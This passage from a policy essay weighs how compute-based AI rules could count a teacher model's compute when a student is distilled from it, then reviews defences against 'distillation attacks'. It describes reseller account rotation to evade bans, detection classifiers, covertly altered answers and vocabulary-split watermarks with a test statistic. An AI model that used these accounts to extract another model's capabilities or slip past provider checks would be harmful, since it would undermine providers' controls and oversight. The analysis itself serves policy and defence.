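Adding parents' compute to a model's total can mislead when successive models are about the same size. If a developer trains five models in a row with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and each learns partly from the last, the fifth has a total of 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though it may be hardly better than the fourth. A rule could avoid this by adding up compute when the same weights are trained further, but counting only the largest single run among a model's teachers. The two cases differ because further training accumulates in the same parameters, whereas a second teacher of equal ability probably repeats much of what the first one taught.

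Model-written text already posted online is a harder problem. As DeepSeek found with V3's base model, a developer can train on other models' answers just by collecting ordinary web pages, and recent pages almost certainly include some text by models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If every such model counted as a teacher, nearly every new model would cross the threshold, which would then no longer distinguish between models.

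So any usable rule has to exempt text that a developer did not deliberately generate or buy. The EU leaves out the generation of public synthetic data, and the exemption for open resources that Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose does much the same. But an exemption for public text lets developers avoid counting a teacher's compute. If the owner of the teacher in the example posted its million traces on a website, the student's total under their proposal would fall from 5.0 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^21, even though the company would train on the same text and get the same model. The six-month rule stops a developer from doing this for itself, but it doesn't stop a friendly company from doing it for the developer, so a regulator would need a rule against arranging a release in advance. New York's phrase about people "acting in concert" might serve as a template.

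### What inheritance would cost a small company

Fine-tuning the example student costs about $3,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for computing, and the traces cost $120,000 at $15 per million tokens. If the teacher's compute counted in full, a company that spent about $123,000 could face the EU's heaviest duties, which legislators wrote for companies that spend millions on a single run.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their remedies would burden few developers, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had passed 10^24. But those counts cover only organisations that can afford to train large models from scratch, and a rule about teacher models would reach anyone who can afford to buy a large model's answers. They concede in a footnote that the number of affected developers could grow significantly, since a team of six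 made Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also report that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

A minimum quantity would exclude many trivial cases. A teacher could count only if it wrote more than, say, a billion tokens of the student's training data. This rule would cover the example student, with 8 billion, but not a model trained on the 817 LIMO examples. A small, well-chosen dataset could still fall below the threshold, but a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on a few hundred model-written replies would not inherit 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

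Regulators could also lower the cost of being covered. If inheritance served only as the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, it would bring a student to the regulator's attention without deciding which safeguards it needs. A company whose student turned out to be harmless would have paid only for an evaluation. A government testing body could also carry out that evaluation, as AISI and CAISI already do for open-weight models. The objection about burdens is therefore strong if the student takes on all of the teacher's duties, but fairly weak if the company only has to report the student.

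### Testing the model or sizing up the developer

A regulator worried about what a student model can do could measure that directly and ignore the model's ancestry. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities and treats compute as a stopgap until better measures mature. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included such a test. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model whose compute suggested it would match, on common benchmarks, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill replaced this with fixed amounts of compute.

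A capability test works even when a model comes from a chain of earlier models, its teacher is unknown or it was trained on public traces. But developers can tune a model to a known test, as GLM-5.2's results on public and private tests suggested, and an evaluator who tries too little may miss what the model can do. Somebody must also decide which of the million-odd models on Hugging Face to test. Capability tests could therefore replace inherited compute as the basis for duties, but they would still need a simple first filter. A plain FLOP count would leave out the distilled students that matter here, while a teacher rule would include them.

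Cost is another possible trigger. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want separate thresholds for cost and for compute. SB 1047's main definition required a model to exceed both, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either one. For distilled models, cost has one advantage over FLOP, because the price of a teacher's answers includes a small share of the teacher's training cost. That share is far too small to matter in practice, since the example student costs $123,000 however it was made. A cost threshold low enough to catch it would also catch thousands of ordinary software projects.

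The joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers suggests regulating organisations instead of models, which avoids arguing over which compute belongs to which model. A rule based on the developer's size would handle in-house distillation well, since Meta would have the same duties for Maverick as for Behemoth. It would also spare the start-up in the example, which is a weakness if the start-up's student model is dangerous. American state laws use size only to add duties for developers who have already passed the compute test, so they miss both cases. A law that used size alone would cover large companies' student models, and capability tests of widely downloaded models could catch some of the rest.

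The joint article's third suggestion is to regulate applications such as medical advice or hiring, which would make a model's parents irrelevant. This would do little to stop someone from running an open-weight student model at home to plan a cyberattack, because no company is offering an application to regulate.

Inference also complicates any count of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. A distilled reasoning model uses some extra compute per answer, because it learns from its teacher to write thousands of tokens before it answers. Under their approach, the example student could pass a threshold without inheriting any compute from its parents, although the conversion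 varies between tasks and they call their own example purely illustrative.

### Treaties that prohibit training

Under a domestic law, a wrong compute count means some unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. Some proposed treaties would prohibit training above a limit, so a wrong count would either ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

The lowest limit in those proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training runs above 10^23. It would therefore be illegal to train a new base like the one in the example, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but a company that already had the base could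 legally fine-tune it on the traces, because that run uses less than a twentieth of the post-training limit.

The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on what a developer adds is a compromise between counting all of the parent's compute and counting none of it. If a derivative inherited everything, any modification of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, including a hospital's light fine-tuning of a model it already uses. If it inherited nothing, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to the strongest model available. The limit is still high for reasoning training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 6 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP by the estimates based on DeepSeek's figures, so the compute limits alone would have allowed DeepSeek to turn V3 into a reasoning model. MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and it would have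 to rely mostly on that prohibition to prevent improvements to existing models that need little compute.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit but counts more kinds of compute toward it. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and also limit how fast a system may compute when it runs. To find a model's training compute, he starts from its output and traces back every computation that could have changed it, including preparing the data, training the model, and training any other model that wrote part of its input. He stops tracing a branch where a person has significantly changed the material. For example, copying a model's trace straight into a training file would add that model's compute to the count, but using an answer that a programmer had substantially rewritten would not.

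Of these proposals, this one counts inherited compute most fully. The example student would have at least 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, plus more for any model-written pages in the base's training data, and would remain well below the cap. The proposal also handles public traces better than the EU's rule or the exemption for open resources, because posting text on a website does not change the count. But a developer would have to judge how much editing is significant, and nobody could do that page by page for 15 trillion tokens of web text. Aguirre recognises that regulators would have to approximate a full count.

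A hard cap on this count could prohibit a student model while allowing its stronger teacher. Suppose a developer legally trains a teacher with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP and then distils it into a small student whose own training takes 2 × 10^25. The student's total is 1.01 × 10^27, which is over the cap. Counting only the largest run among the teachers would allow the student, but it would also let a developer improve its models step by step, each learning from the last, without any single run reaching the cap. For a treaty meant to stop such progress, prohibiting a few weak students may be acceptable.

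Chemical treaties faced a similar question about which production to count. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, defines a country's production as the amount it makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved methods and the amount used entirely as feedstock for making other chemicals. Subtracting feedstock is reasonable because, apart from leaks, it is used up in manufacturing and can no longer reach the ozone layer. That reasoning does not extend to the compute of a teacher used only to train students, because distillation does not use up the teacher. After writing a million traces, the teacher is as capable as before, and its owner can use it, sell access to it, or train another thousand students on it. If a treaty subtracted the teacher's compute, one exempt training run could supply any number of models, and the count would omit the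 most capable model in the chain.

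## Controlling access to the teacher model

A rule that counts a teacher's compute applies to a student only after the student's developer has collected the teacher's answers. The teacher's owner can act earlier by limiting who gets those answers and what they contain. Anthropic and OpenAI do this mainly to stop competitors from copying their models, and the US government has encouraged it since April 2026.

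### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are probably the most useful text a student model can train on, judging by the gains of models distilled from R1. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning models. A developer can also return a summary, which gives users the gist but leaves out much of the checking and backtracking that a student would learn from.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer's software receives the encrypted text and sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. On its newest models, the service now rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages before the encrypted text have changed. This rule covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for some other models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse.

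These controls also place part of the burden on honest developers. Many edit conversations midway, for example to shorten a long one or add a tool, and they must now adapt their software or let the service drop the earlier reasoning. Dropping it can make Claude write much more text, which customers pay for. Hiding the reasoning also gives customers less information when an answer looks wrong.

Hiding traces does not prevent other uses of a teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists three: writing synthetic data, cleaning datasets and grading a student's attempts. A developer with a strong base model may not need traces, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero.

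### Contracts and customer checks

OpenAI bans the use of its output to build competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission for such use, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Such terms deter companies that have American customers or assets to lose. They did little to deter the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of breaking them, which presumably knew they were doing so and expected a trivial penalty, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. IAPS, a policy institute that favours government action, concludes that detection without enforcement won't change their behaviour. A contract also normally binds only the customer who accepted it, not someone who later obtains the model's output.

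Contracts also restrict legitimate work. A university group that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers has to decide whether its model competes with Anthropic's, under terms that Anthropic wrote.

Checks on customers' identity and location are meant to keep forbidden buyers out. Anthropic refuses commercial access even to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But resellers buy access through many accounts, and Anthropic reports that when it bans one, another takes its place. Stricter checks would raise the resellers' costs, but they would also apply to every ordinary customer.

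### Spotting bulk collection

Collecting billions of tokens leaves a pattern, such as a new account immediately using its full allowance. Anthropic screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a program that flags likely attempts to extract reasoning, and then limits or bans the accounts responsible. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, estimates that the company's new methods together cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic measured this itself, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

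A 99 per cent cut leaves a tenth as much text as a 90 per cent cut. The table applies both cuts to the campaigns that Anthropic reported earlier, using Lambert's assumption about tokens per exchange. It applies them to all the text, although Anthropic's estimate is for reasoning tokens.

| Company | Tokens collected | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 3.4–8.5 billion | 0.3–0.9 billion |
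| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 13–33 billion | 1.3–3.3 billion |
| Alibaba | 290–720 billion | 29–72 billion | 2.9–7.2 billion |

DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in a supervised stage of R1's training. All three companies could still have collected roughly that much or more after a 90 per cent cut, but only Alibaba could have after a 99 per cent cut.

There is some evidence from outside Anthropic that the defences work. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is a single anonymous account, and a model of about three trillion parameters could be late for many reasons.

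Anthropic claims that its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even so, most blocked requests could be legitimate if distillation is rare. If 1,000 of every million requests came from distillers and the classifier caught 900 of them, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would also block 999 of the other 999,000 requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer receives no answer, Clubic reports. Anthropic also loses revenue, since it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

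### Altered answers and hidden marks

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. A developer can do this even if it is not sure enough to ban the account, and the distiller may waste training compute on poor data.

However, small errors may do little harm to a student model. The s1 student improved greatly although nearly half of its teacher's answers were wrong. Unclear or badly ordered steps might do more damage, given how much solution quality mattered in the LIMO experiments. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

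A customer suspected by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic faced this objection in June, after it released Claude Fable 5 with invisible safeguards against requests it classed as frontier language-model development. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), invisible safeguards can be narrower and quicker to build because outsiders cannot easily probe them. Anthropic nonetheless called them "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and began telling users whenever it passed their request to an older model.

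Marks in a teacher's output can provide evidence after the fact. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the teacher slightly favours one half. A reader notices nothing, but a student trained on enough of the text may pick up the same preference. Someone who knows the rule can then test the student:

test score = (share of tokens from the favoured half − 0.5) × 2 × √(number of tokens)

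If the student picks from the favoured half 52 per cent of the time over 10,000 tokens, the score is 4. If tokens are independent, chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 30,000 tests. Over 400 tokens, the same preference gives a score of only 0.8, which chance could easily produce. Code carries a weaker mark because it often leaves little choice about the next token. This is a problem because coding was a main target of the reported campaigns.

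In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in many Chinese models (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Such a watermark would be good evidence that a student model had trained on text from an American model, but not that its developer had collected the text improperly, because web pages now contain many answers from American models. To tell whether the text was collected improperly or came from the web, a company would need separate watermarks for suspected accounts, or other evidence of who collected it.

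### Sharing information between companies

A company that spreads its requests across several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each one. CNAS explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, they deal with Amazon, which promises not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. Amazon can see the whole exchange, but Anthropic may see little or nothing. Cloud companies also have less reason to look for distillers, since they sell access to many developers' models, including those of the accused Chinese companies.

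Some developers already warn one another about suspicious accounts through the Frontier Model Forum, but fear of antitrust law discourages such sharing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, whose author works at the Law Reform Institute. The institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement, which reassured companies that they could share cybersecurity information. Such guidance seems reasonable for lists of fraudulent accounts, but it should not let the largest developers agree on which customers to serve, because together they could shut out a small competitor.

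### The White House memo and the House bill

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security, it commits the administration to sharing intelligence with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposes no penalty. In a follow-up memo, IAPS argued that the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

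U.S. House bill H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026. The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine who has carried out "model extraction attacks", and would require it to publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would run a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report attacks. A committee of officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze the property of any identified attacker.

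As introduced, the bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying gets around access controls, relies on false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such use. Any one of the three is enough, so an American developer's terms of service would help to define who could face sanctions. The bill sets no compute threshold and no test of what the student model can do. An "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts an attack, so a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms could qualify, but an American company that did the same could not.

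The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Just Security reported that the bill might be added to the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January.

### Sanctions and export controls

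Some advocates of sanctions want to use existing powers. IAPS proposes considering the accused companies for the Entity List and for sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires the president to impose at least five of twelve penalties on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. IAPS concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation, and LawAI, a legal research institute, cautions against assuming that distillation is theft. The theft claim is difficult to make because the developer sells the model's answers to anyone it accepts as a customer. An earlier article in Just Security proposed starting with the Entity List and moving to broader sanctions if the conduct continued.

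Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou adds that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might make immediate government action less necessary.

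Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would also raise hard questions for American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, and a freeze on Moonshot's property might make payments under such an arrangement illegal.

The Senate's proposed defence bill would restrict purchases instead. Zhou reports that it would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, and models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The rule would thus consider what a model was derived from, without counting FLOP. Composer 2 would probably be covered. Whether the rule covered Inkling, which used some data from Kimi K2.5 in post-training, would depend on the meaning of "substantially".

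The strongest government step so far is a Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would hurt certain Chinese developers sooner, because those defences affect post-training for intermediate releases, while the computing limits would greatly affect pre-training for flagship models.

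### Arguments for and against restriction

Supporters of access controls argue that distillation lets followers benefit from research they did not pay for. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. If rivals can reproduce much of the result cheaply, investors may fund less research. Supporters also raise a national security concern about who uses the student model. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

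Supporters of access controls add that a student may acquire a teacher's dangerous skills but not its safeguards. This concern is serious but only partly about distillation, since a model that gained the same skills through its own reinforcement learning would pose the same problem once its developer published the weights.

Critics fear that restrictions will also cover ordinary research. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a Qwen model on them. The researchers published their method openly and warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) supports legislation against large-scale theft but calls for changes to H.R. 8283 so that it does not discourage legitimate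 research.

Fedasiuk would punish fraud and leave distillation legal. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can train on them, and that preventing distillation would protect two or three leading companies while harming everyone else. Punishing only fraud is the best rule, since fake accounts and false credentials are easier to define and prove than how much one model learned from another. Critics also see a double standard in companies that trained on other people's books and web pages without asking and now object when others train on their models' text. That does not excuse fraud, but it weakens the claim that learning from somebody's output is itself theft.

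China's government defends distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, after Bessent's threat, the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures. One option would be to discourage its developers from publishing weights, which would hurt American companies that build on them.

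### Teachers that need no permission

Access controls work best when the student's developer has to query the teacher through its owner. But the developer may be able to get the teacher's answers elsewhere, because users post their conversations online and third parties that handle conversations can keep the logs and sell them. In such cases the teacher's owner sees only ordinary customer use.

No provider controls access to a teacher model whose weights are public. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can freely learn from that model. A company that loses access to Claude can still learn from the best open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only a few months. A model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive to run, but a developer who runs it can use white-box distillation, which closed services do not fully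 allow.
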